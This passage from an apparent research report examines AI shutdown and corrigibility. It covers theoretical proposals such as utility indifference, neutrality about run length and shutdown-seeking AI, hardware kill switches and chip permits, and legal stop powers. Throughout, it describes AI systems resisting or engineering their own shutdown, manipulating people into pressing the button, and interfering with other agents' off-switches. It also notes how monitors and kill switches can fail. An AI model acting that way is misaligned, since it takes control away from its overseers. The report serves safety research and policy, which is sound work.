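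The formula can also give the AI a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose the AI will receive 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 on average. It can raise this to 10 by building a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, which is worth 10, and the compensation makes a press worth the same amount. A capable AI might arrange its own shutdown after any bad result, perhaps by doing something alarming so that people press the button. Soares and colleagues think a different method of reasoning about the AI's choices might fix this.

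Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tried to solve the problem with a safety layer around an agent of any ability. He proved that the layer works in a large set of simulated worlds and gives the agent an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. This improves on indifference, which gives an agent no reason to protect its shutdown button or anything connected to it. But the proofs assume that the world is not hostile. An attacker may be strong enough to break the layer, and Holtman left open how the agent should then behave.

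### Why useful agents tend to care about shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley tried to find out which assumptions make the shutdown problem so hard. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley proved three theorems about agents that choose between leaving their shutdown button alone, trying to prevent someone from pressing it, and trying to get it pressed.

The first theorem shows that, under six conditions, an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers it unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers that. Most of the conditions are ordinary rules of consistent choice. The most questionable one is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button.

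The second theorem suggests that useful agents will nearly always have a preference about the button. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover between 0 and 5 of them in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, meaning it can rank any two outcomes or count them as exactly equal, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other.

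According to the third theorem, patient agents will give up more than impatient ones to control the shutdown button. A fact-finding agent that would give up 50 facts today to get 101 tomorrow will also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown tonight. An impatient agent would be less useful, though, since most worthwhile work requires giving something up now to gain more later.

Thornley doubts that training an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button would be enough. People could punish every kind of interference they thought of, but the agent might learn to avoid only those kinds. A powerful agent might, for example, enlist other agents to block the button. Its dislike of interfering might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity that never came up in training.

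Thorstad replies that Thornley's first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog may want to eat something it finds in the street but still drop it when its owner tells it to. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes would treat ignoring a request to stop differently from continuing when nobody has made one, so it would not meet Thornley's condition about interference. To show that shutdown is hard in a catastrophe, Thornley would need to argue that agents will care so little about people that they ignore an emphatic warning.

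Thorstad also criticises a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about situations an agent never met in training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. They argue that for every such goal that favours shutting down in a new situation, many others favour carrying on, so the agent will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that modern models generalise from their training. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

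His objection to the equal-likelihood assumption is convincing, but it does not show that training will lead models to accept shutdown. If models generalise from training, what they learn about shutdown depends on which examples developers include. Shutdown orders that interrupt useful work are a small part of most training, and the experiments with current models show that compliance can vary sharply with wording.

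Paul Christiano, an American AI researcher, is more hopeful about training. He argues that corrigibility is a "broad basin", meaning that a roughly corrigible AI will help people correct its remaining faults and so become more corrigible over time. If he is right, training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could produce a stable result even if it is imperfect at first. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews this argument and the case that training could produce AIs that guard their goals, and concludes that no result yet settles the question.

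### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's own solution, proposed in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to give up complete preferences and train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers a long run with five facts to a long run with four. It has no preference between any long run and any short one, however many facts they contain, meaning that it chooses between them at random.

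Thornley points out that people have similar preferences. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Giving each flavour a score can't represent this pattern, because pistachio's score would have to equal both mint scores, which differ.

Real agents rarely choose how long they run, but their actions can make shutdown more or less likely. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, his kind of agent will maximise expected value while ignoring how its actions affect the probability of each run length. He calls this property Neutrality+. For example, such an agent would not give up one unit of value at every run length just to make an early shutdown much less likely.

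| | Value if shut down early | Value if it runs to the end | Chance of running to the end | Ordinary expected value | Sum used under Neutrality+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 | 30 |
| Pay to interfere | 9 | 19 | 99% | 18.9 | 28 |

An ordinary agent would use resources to prevent its shutdown, because a longer run is worth more to it. Thornley's agent adds up the values it expects from each possible length of run without multiplying them by their probabilities, so it gains nothing by making a long run more likely. It considers only the resources it would lose by resisting, and therefore leaves the switch alone. It behaves roughly as a person might who was certain that nothing they did could affect when they would die.

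The proposal is attractive mainly because the agent's other goals hardly matter. An agent that cared only about making paperclips would still not give anything up to avoid shutdown. Thornley also thinks this pattern should be easier to train than a general respect for human wishes, because it doesn't depend on what people want. He offers it as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to align an AI fully and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

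Philosophers have long objected that incomplete preferences leave an agent open to exploitation. Somebody could offer it a series of trades, each acceptable to it, that left it with something worse than it started with. An agent that foresaw this might complete its own preferences and begin to care about shutdown. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but for engineering purposes it matters only that developers can train an agent to do it.

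### Training agents not to prefer longer runs

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested the proposal on small agents that collect coins on a grid of up to five by five squares. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown, so the agent can choose a short run or a long one. The training reward for a coin is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the coin's value, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose. The rest of the formula discourages the agent from repeatedly choosing the same length. The agent plays the same grid many times, and i is the number of the current attempt. The number of possible lengths is k, and a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length. The team set λ to 0.9.

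If an agent has chosen the long run in its first four attempts, another long run on the fifth would multiply its reward by 0.81, and a short one by about 1.23. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate. Its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as it can.

Cullen and colleagues trained the agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. They scored neutrality from 0, for always choosing the same length, to 1, for an even split between two lengths. Agents trained with two different algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77. An agent that chose one length about 79 per cent of the time would score 0.75, so these agents still noticeably favoured one length. They collected about three-quarters of the coins available in the lengths they chose, 11 and 18 per cent more than agents with ordinary rewards. The team suspects that choosing randomly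 kept the agents from relying too heavily on the training grids.

Language models did better on a simpler, written version of the task. A typical prompt offers a coin worth 2 within reach, a coin worth 4 that requires pressing the delay button first, and three worse options. After training, the language model always picked the best coin for the length it chose. Its neutrality score was 0.96, equivalent to a split of about 62 to 38 between the two lengths.

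These results show that developers can train the pattern and that it extends to new examples of the same task. But picking from five written options is very different from running a company's servers for a week, and Cullen and colleagues say larger and more realistic tests are a priority.

Thorstad objects that neutrality greatly reduces what an agent achieves. In the coin example, an ordinary agent always presses the delay button and collects 4, while a neutral one averages 3. If the far coin were worth 100, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral one would average 51. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness leaves out this loss because it compares an agent only with the best it could have done in a run of the same length. They chose this measure deliberately, since an agent that always took the longer run would have the preference they are trying to remove.

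A neutral agent gives up the benefits of extending its own life, but it can work as well as any other agent within a given length of time. This loss matters less when people decide how long the agent runs. It is large only when the job requires an agent to keep itself running, as with a spacecraft's computer or software that has to survive faults without help.

### An AI that wants to be off

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) suggest building an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down, and letting it reach that goal by doing useful work. For instance, the AI might manage a company's accounts because its owners will switch it off once the accounts are finished.

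This design includes a tripwire. If the AI found a way out of its owners' control, it could switch itself off. The owners would lose some work, but they would learn that the AI had become dangerously capable, and nobody would get hurt.

Soares and colleagues had anticipated the main objection to an AI that wants to be off, which is that it may manipulate people into switching it off. If its owners stop it whenever it causes harm, causing harm becomes the quickest way to get what it wants. Goldstein and Robinson think the problem is not so serious. It looks smallest when the AI could easily reach its own switch if it escaped, because it would not need to involve anyone else. It is more worrying when the switch is well protected, as people would normally want it to be.

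### Putting obedience above the task

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a more direct approach. It gives an agent five goals in strict order of importance: deferring to people, keeping its off-switch within their reach, telling the truth, limiting its side effects, and doing its task. It weights them so that no amount of success at a lower goal can make up for failing at a higher one. For example, if the task can earn at most 1 point and obeying a shutdown order earns 2, the agent scores higher by obeying than by finishing the task first.

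Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where neither side has full information. He then extends the result, with a weaker guarantee, to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. If training instils each goal with only a small error, the chance of a violation is limited but not zero.

Keeping the goals separate avoids a problem with ordinary training, which combines obedience and task success into a single score, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. But somebody still has to define and train "deferring to people" and "keeping the switch within reach", and Thornley doubts that anyone can train these complicated ideas reliably. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether a tampered-with agent will ever break the rules, although checking over a limited period is possible.

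### Does the AI leave other systems' off-switches alone?

Suppose an AI manages a factory and gives work to a purchasing agent that another company built. If somebody orders the purchasing agent to shut down, the factory AI could interfere even if it has no wish to protect itself, because it gets more done with the purchasing agent running.

Thornley's proposal does not prevent this, because it only makes an agent neutral about how long the agent itself runs. The manager runs for the same length of time whether the purchasing agent works all month or stops on the tenth day, so it can prefer that the purchasing agent keep working and give something up to make that happen. Thornley notes that researchers could use similar conditions wherever they want an agent to have preferences within certain contexts but not between them. Developers could therefore try to make the manager neutral about every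 combination of systems and running times. With only ten systems and two possible running times for each, there would be 1,024 combinations.

Safe interruptibility has a similar gap. Q-learning ignores interruptions to the agent's own actions, but when somebody stops the purchasing agent, this changes the manager's environment. The manager can learn that certain agents keep stopping and move work to agents that people interrupt less often. When several agents learn together, each can learn from the others' interruptions as well as its own.

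An AI built on utility indifference fails most clearly, since it would give up nothing to make the cranes obey a shutdown order. A shutdown-seeking AI could achieve its goal by switching itself off and leaving the cranes running. If its designers included stopping the cranes in its goal, it would have a reason to stop them as soon as it could, even if someone was standing underneath.

The off-switch game adapts more easily. The manager can treat "keep the purchasing agent running" as an action whose value it doesn't know, and the order to stop as evidence about that value. But the manager watches the purchasing agent all day, so it may be very confident that the agent is harmless and have good reason to think that the person giving the order knows less. Both make it more likely to override the order. This is a serious weakness, since people would put an AI in charge of systems largely because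 they couldn't follow those systems closely themselves.

The proposals by Soares and colleagues, Holtman, and Nayebi come closest to covering the factory. The conditions for corrigibility extend to any system that the AI creates, and Nayebi's proof covers agents that create others. The cranes' software and the manager's agents would therefore be covered. The purchasing agent might not be, because the manager did not build it. The peers that models protected in the Berkeley experiments might not be covered either, for the same reason. Designers could add a rule that the AI must preserve people's ability to shut down every system it can influence, but they would then have to decide whose orders the AI should follow when the systems have different owners.

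A manager also can't be indifferent to whether its systems are running. It should restart the cooling plant after a crash, but leave it off if a person has switched it off. Of the designs described here, the off-switch game best explains why an AI should treat these cases differently, because a person's decision gives the AI information about what that person wants, which a crash doesn't. The manager still needs a reliable way to tell an order from a fault.

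Soares and colleagues ask what an AI that manages other machines should do if it is ordered to shut down halfway through constructing a building. If every machine stops at once, a crane may be left holding a load over people's heads. But if the AI makes the site safe first, parts of the AI may have to keep running for hours or days after the order.

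## Can an off-switch be built that no AI can operate or block?

Refineries and chemical plants have relied for decades on shutdown systems that the computer running the plant cannot override. Feldgoise and colleagues cite these systems as the established form of what policymakers now call an AI kill switch. A similar design could prevent any AI from controlling or blocking the step that carries out a shutdown order. The earlier steps, noticing a danger and deciding to shut the AI down, are harder to protect because no simple instrument can measure whether an AI has become dangerous.

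### How a refinery stops itself

A refinery's ordinary controller keeps temperatures and pressures at the values its operators set. A separate safety instrumented system exists only to stop the process when a reading passes a fixed limit. It has its own sensors, its own logic for comparing readings with the limit, and its own actuators, such as valves that shut off fuel. If the ordinary controller fails and leaves a heater on, the safety system can still detect the rising pressure and close the fuel valve. The ordinary controller isn't connected to that valve, so it can't hold the valve open.

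Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, says in *Control systems* that ordinary controls should be "independent and separate" from the safety system, because faults in those controls can make emergencies more frequent.

Loss of power also stops the process. Typically, an electric current keeps the valve open, and a spring shuts it when the current stops. A broken wire or a failed logic unit therefore closes the valve, without anyone having to send a signal that might not arrive.

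Sensors can miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and a false alarm that halts a refinery is expensive. Many plants therefore install three sensors and stop the process when at least two detect a danger. If each sensor misses 1 per cent of dangers and gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the combined system makes each kind of error about 0.03 per cent of the time.

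| What triggers a stop | Dangers missed | False stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | About 2% |
| Both of two sensors | About 2% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Only the last arrangement makes both kinds of error much rarer than they are with a single sensor. It works less well if the sensors share a fault, so engineers often combine sensors that come from different manufacturers or use different measuring methods.

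A stuck valve gives no sign of it until someone tries to use the valve. HSE therefore tells inspectors to look for periodic testing that reveals hidden dangerous faults. If a valve has a 2 per cent chance of sticking each year and staff test it once a year, it will be stuck, on average, about 1 per cent of the time. If they don't test it for ten years, the average over that period rises to about 9 per cent.

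Engineers grade the whole system by its safety integrity level. The levels below are for a system that the plant needs no more than about once a year.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

For systems that work continuously, HSE accepts no claim better than one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

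Nobody can show such reliability by testing alone. Establishing even a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 successful tests in a row. Designers instead calculate the failure rate from records of how often each type of valve and sensor fails. AI monitors have no comparable records, and their mistakes depend partly on whether someone is trying to deceive them. Even the lowest level allows no more than 1 failure in 10, and Anthropic's monitor failed far more often than that in its published tests, although those used specially designed attacks.

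### What an AI data centre has and lacks

Data centres have some of these features, mainly to protect equipment. Breakers open when the current is too high, and chips slow down or switch off when they overheat, whatever the software is doing.

| Industrial feature | Typical AI data centre |
| --- | --- |
| Separate sensors, logic and actuators | Present for fire, heat and electrical faults, but orders to stop an AI usually travel through the same networks and accounts as other work |
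| Loss of power means stop | Absent, because batteries and generators keep the computers on |
| Voting sensors | Common for fire detection, but no sensor measures whether an AI is dangerous |
| Regular testing | Staff test whether the site stays on, but seldom whether they can stop all of it |
| Known chance of failure | Available for power and cooling equipment, but not for stopping an AI |

The electrical part is the easiest to fix. A spring-loaded breaker between the backup supply and the servers would cut grid and backup power together. Some computer rooms already have an emergency power-off button that does this, mainly to protect firefighters and staff. If the button's wiring has no connection to the site's computers, no AI can press or block it. But the button works in only one building, and somebody has to be there and be willing to press it.

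OpenAI's Control Room is fail-safe like the refinery valve, but it is software on the company's own systems, so it lacks the valve's physical separation.

Regular tests would show whether any of this equipment works. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't take part. ControlAI compares this with the test messages that keep the hotline between Washington and Moscow ready. The drills would disrupt services for only ten minutes a year, and would also reveal which customers can't cope without AI. They would reveal little about the effects of a longer shutdown, because most organisations can manage without almost any service for five minutes.

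### From one chip to a whole site

No single switch suits every incident. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast a criminal who misuses a commercial model with an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge. A developer can stop the criminal by closing an account, or a network operator can do so by blocking one address. Several companies may have to coordinate their use of broader switches to stop the agent.

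In practice, the people who hold each switch, and the side effects of using it, would usually be these.

| What someone switches off | Who holds the switch | What else stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to the model through the developer's service | The developer | That customer's legitimate work |
| The harness, a program that connects a model to its tools | The company that runs the harness | Other agents that use it |
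| One network address | A network operator or cloud host | Other people's traffic through that address |
| Connections among many addresses | Several network operators | Unrelated services on those networks |
| One chip | The data-centre operator | Other jobs on the chip, and often a larger job spread over many chips |
| A whole data centre | The data-centre operator | Every customer's work in the building |

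An off-switch is only as independent of AI as the systems people use to operate it. Closing an account or blocking an address requires software, which an AI might manage. A technician can unplug a server by hand, but needs records from the scheduling software to know which one. Switching off the whole building makes those records unnecessary, but it also cuts off service to every other customer.

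### A chip that needs a permit

A chip that runs only with a current licence can stop without anyone having to find it. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed such a design for data-centre AI chips in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). A protected module on each chip would check for a current licence and block the chip if there wasn't one. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically.

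*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a more detailed version with many small circuits called security blocks. Each block works as follows.

1. When the chip powers up, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the chip cannot work.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a permit that is valid only for that number.
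4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each computing operation uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old permit. Petrie chose expiring permits because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a shielded chip in an unknown place. Like the refinery valve, the chip stops if it receives no signal.

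Petrie would put thousands of these blocks on each chip, each controlling an essential function, so that defeating a few would achieve nothing. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million. That is less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip.

The allowance counts operations rather than hours, so a permit for one day's work at full speed would last ten days at a tenth of the speed. A permit that expires on a set date needs a clock that the owner can't change. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable clock among the requirements for rules that depend on time.

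The length of a permit determines how quickly a shutdown takes effect. Petrie suggests permits that last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't stop chips in legitimate use. Suppose each chip receives a seven-day permit once a week, with renewals spread evenly over the week. If the authoriser stopped issuing permits, half of the chips would still be running three and a half days later. One-hour permits would stop an AI much sooner, but any network failure longer than an hour would also stop legitimate work. Chip permits are therefore better suited to ending a long crisis, or disabling stolen chips, than to stopping an agent in the middle of an attack.

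### Rules that governments could change

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more adaptable system, which would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a second chip through which all data and instructions must pass. This processor could enforce many rules, such as a limit on the computing used to train a model or a requirement to run only in approved places. It could also prove to outsiders that the owner had kept a rule, without revealing the model.

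The guarantee processor would require a software update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and would block the AI chip if none arrived. The chip's owner might set the rules, or a group of governments might set them jointly. If someone tampered with the enclosure, a detector would erase the secret keys inside and could also disable the chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues keep this detector separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. An AI that took over the guarantee processor could still block the chip, but could not use the detector to disable it permanently.

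### What engineers have built so far

CNAS points out that many of the parts are already in commercial use. iPhones use protected hardware to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centres. Manufacturers have not usually designed these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS suggests starting with software updates on exported chips, then making tampering leave visible traces that inspectors can find, and finally making chips resist tampering altogether. It estimates that leading companies would need 18 months to four years.

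Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware. Cloud providers' power to cut off customers, physical inspections and export controls are usable today. Off-switches inside chips and hardware-enforced licences still need research and development. After development, Ansari allows four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If development began in January 2027, the switches would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

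Some recent designs have been prototyped or tested. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that developers demonstrated an early prototype of the flexible guarantee system in November 2024, the same month that projects of this kind received about $4 million in funding. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026) describes an off-switch that Forzani designed at Princeton and tested in the circuit designs of two graphics chips. The switch accepted genuine shutdown messages and rejected copies of old ones. Its security circuit would take up less than a millionth of a large chip's area, and checking a message took about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond.

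Forzani's switch is much faster than an expiring permit, but it acts only when a message arrives, so the chip keeps running if none comes. The switch also depends on a trusted outside monitor to send the message, and using an AI as the monitor would bring back all the difficulties of letting one AI stop another. A chip could have both mechanisms, with a message for emergencies and an expiring permit in case the message fails.

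Another possibility is to slow the chip down. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object that a full stop halts unrelated work and requires near-certainty that the threat is serious. They simulated an NVIDIA A100 chip and restricted parts of its memory system, using controls that no software could reach. Cutting the capacity of a shared memory store to an eighth made the chip about 80 per cent slower at processing a user's request, but barely affected how fast it wrote the reply. Making the same store respond eight times more slowly slowed the reply but barely affected the processing of the request. Together, the two controls could slow both stages.

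A model slowed to a fifth of its normal speed would do only six minutes' worth of work in the 30 minutes that OpenAI's staff have to rule out a false alarm. Slowing a model is also much less disruptive than stopping it by mistake, so operators could do it on weaker evidence. But a fast agent may still do serious damage with six minutes' worth of work, and the results so far come only from a simulation.

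### MIRI's plan for a worldwide halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation, wants governments to prepare to stop frontier AI everywhere. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed for this an "Off Switch". It would allow a "Halt", a worldwide stop to developing and using frontier AI until researchers could justify confidence that continuing was safe, which might take decades.

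Barnett and Scher favour a halt because they expect superhuman AI to escape control by default. They argue that people who disagree should still want the capacity to halt, because it would also help against terrorism and other threats. This is a persuasive case for building the capacity, but governments might use it for other purposes. Barnett and Scher themselves rate the risk of lasting authoritarian rule under their preferred plan as medium.

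Tracking chips is central to the plan, because officials can't inspect or shut down machines they can't find. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated how ready each measure is.

| Readiness | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| High: no technical obstacle | Tracking chip shipments; inspecting data centres; continuous government monitoring on site; controls at the level of a data centre |
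| Medium: needs significant work | Moving chips into a small number of declared data centres; deciding which sites need monitoring |
| Low: no working prototype, or important parts undefined | Chips that report their own location or enforce rules; software that monitors AI work; AI systems that audit AI developers |

Most of the measures in the top row depend on people and ordinary equipment, while those in the bottom row depend on automation. Governments could therefore begin without relying on AI. But the top-row measures take a lot of labour and can't be continuous, as Ansari notes about inspections.

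*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns the plan into a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

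The treaty would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. If each chip ran at half its peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower limit in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years. The rule would therefore make secret large-scale training very slow.

It would do less to stop a finished model from running. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. The draft deliberately lets people keep using existing AI, so stopping a dangerous model that had already spread would need other measures. In an appendix on emergencies, Barnett and colleagues list some, including identity checks at cloud companies and payment services that a rogue AI might use. They accept that tracking down every copy could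 be effectively impossible.

Scher and colleagues believe the treaty could prevent superhuman AI if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that better training methods could undermine the treaty. The treaty also bans research that would lead to such methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could check compliance with this ban, but does not settle which research it should cover. MIRI argues that even if some countries refused to join, a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could still detect and deter secret projects. This argument is strongest while few countries can make the chips.

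### The off-switch as a target

NVIDIA, which designs the chips that most AI companies use, opposes building off-switches into them. Its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that such a switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". An attacker could use it to disable the hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems that also run on NVIDIA's chips. A flaw in hardware is also harder to fix than one in software. According to PC Gamer, NVIDIA published the post after China's internet regulator summoned it to explain whether its H20 chips had hidden access.

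NVIDIA's main historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence damaged trust. CNAS (2024) also treats Clipper as a bad design, but contrasts it with the security module in Apple's devices, which deters theft and blocks unauthorised software. The permit systems are closer to Apple's module in that their designers want the mechanism to be public and open to inspection, but as with Clipper, an outside authority holds a key that affects other people's machines.

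NVIDIA prefers optional software that the user controls. That is reasonable for finding a lost phone, but an off-switch that the owner's software can disable offers little protection against an AI that controls that software.

The company's objection to a single point of failure is harder to answer. Petrie acknowledges that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips that relied on it would stop working permanently. A thief who copied the key could approve any chip. He recommends storing backups in different places, requiring several parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips. These measures reduce the danger but don't eliminate it.

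In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, and the controllers went into their fail-safe state and shut the plant down. A fail-safe design makes many attacks end in a stoppage rather than an explosion. That suits a chemical plant but not a hospital scanner, which is a reason to use permits only in data-centre chips, as CNAS broadly recommends, and to keep them out of the medical and traffic equipment on NVIDIA's list.

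### Old chips and foreign buyers

New rules wouldn't change the chips that companies already own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that these chips will stay in use during a long transition, outside any control built into hardware. But their share could fall quickly. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing capacity will grow tenfold in two years. If every new chip had an off-switch from the start of those two years, older chips would provide at most a tenth of the total by the end. They could still provide as much computing power as the whole world had when the rule began, so inspectors would have to keep track of them.

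Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, argues that chips with such switches would cost more and that foreign customers would fear a unilateral shutdown by the US government. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, describes similar concerns in Europe about tracking. Buyers who are worried enough could turn to Chinese chips, which an American-led system wouldn't control. Ansari considers sovereignty the main obstacle to remote disablement, ahead of the engineering.

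Sharing the key could partly address this concern. If three of five governments had to sign every renewal, no single government could stop the chips or keep them running. Any three could stop them by refusing to sign. Governments would still have to agree on which five would share the key, and Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

Tracking chips without building in an off-switch may be easier to accept. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, supports a US bill called the Chip Security Act, which explicitly doesn't require a kill switch. The group favours estimating a chip's location to within about 50 miles by timing signals, which needs only a software update. This would help officials find chips, but they would need another way to shut them down.

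### Who signs the permits?

*Resourced Authority* (2026) treats custody of the signing key as a basic assumption of such systems, because whoever holds the key controls the chips, whatever the law says. Its design separates a slow process, in which people or institutions decide how much computing to permit, from a fast one, in which the chip enforces the limit by itself without a network connection.

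In Petrie's example, a million chips each have a thousand security blocks, and each block needs two permits a day. That makes 2 billion permits a day, or about 23,000 a second, so the signing has to be automatic. It doesn't have to involve AI, though. A simple program on a dedicated computer could check each request against a list of approved data centres.

People could then approve the list. If the million chips were in 500 data centres and each centre needed approval once a week, officials would make about 100 decisions every working day. Any unapproved centre would drop off the list, and its chips would stop when their permits ran out. An AI that took over the data centres could not sign permits or stop them from expiring.

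Officials who relied on an AI's summaries of each site's activity would again depend on that AI for evidence. Inspectors could check the summaries by visiting a random sample of sites, provided that people, not the AI, drew the sample.

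## Who has the legal power to order a shutdown?

No US law gives officials a power designed specifically for shutting down a dangerous AI. When the US government restricted two Claude models in June 2026, it used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. European regulators can order some AI products off the market. Lawmakers in Washington, Sacramento and London considered broader emergency powers during 2026 but had not enacted any by 5 December.

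| Law or proposal | Status on 5 December 2026 | Who could stop an AI under it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, though companies may not have to comply yet | The people overseeing a high-risk system |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Law since 2025 | Nobody, because legislators removed the off-switch rule |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developers and operators of computing clusters |
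| California's November 2026 recommendations | Not yet a bill | Developers, or state officials if developers refuse |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | Introduced in July 2026, not law | Developers, on their own or on Homeland Security's orders |
| Lord Clement-Jones's amendment, UK | The government opposes it | The UK government |
| Vendor directions, UK | Government proposal for a bill still in Parliament | Organisations that use a product, on a minister's orders |

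### A stop button in EU law

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general rule that people must be able to stop an AI. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose job candidates or that help to keep infrastructure safe. Developers must design these systems so that the people in charge can use a "stop" button or something similar to make them "come to a halt in a safe state". Organisations that use these systems must assign people with enough training and authority to oversee them.

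Lawmakers changed this wording during drafting. The European Commission's 2021 proposal required the button but not the safe state, so a robot that froze while holding a heavy load might have complied. In 2023 the European Parliament added the safe state, along with an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risks or harm the system's performance. The final law kept the safe state and dropped the exception. That was a good decision, because a company could have used the exception to argue that its AI was too capable for anyone to interrupt.

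Article 14 covers some of the AI that runs infrastructure. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in traffic, water, gas, heating or electricity systems. The final version added critical digital infrastructure, which includes data centres and cloud services. The Act's introductory notes define a safety component as something that protects people or property but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function, such as fire-alarm controls in a cloud computing centre. An AI that adjusts a data centre's cooling to save energy probably doesn't qualify. The notes also leave out components used only for cybersecurity, which could exclude an AI monitor that watches for intruders.

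A company may let another AI press the stop button, as long as people can press it too. If the button worked only through an AI that could ignore it, a regulator could reasonably argue that people could no longer stop the system.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives control of the stop button to whoever is using the system. Officials who want to order a shutdown have to use other parts of the Act. National regulators can make a company withdraw or recall a dangerous AI system. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply only to the EU market, so a model withdrawn from Europe can keep running elsewhere.

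The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models were due to begin in August 2026. Article 14, one of the rules for high-risk systems, was due to apply from the same month, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those rules until December 2027 for infrastructure and most other listed uses.

### The rule Montana removed

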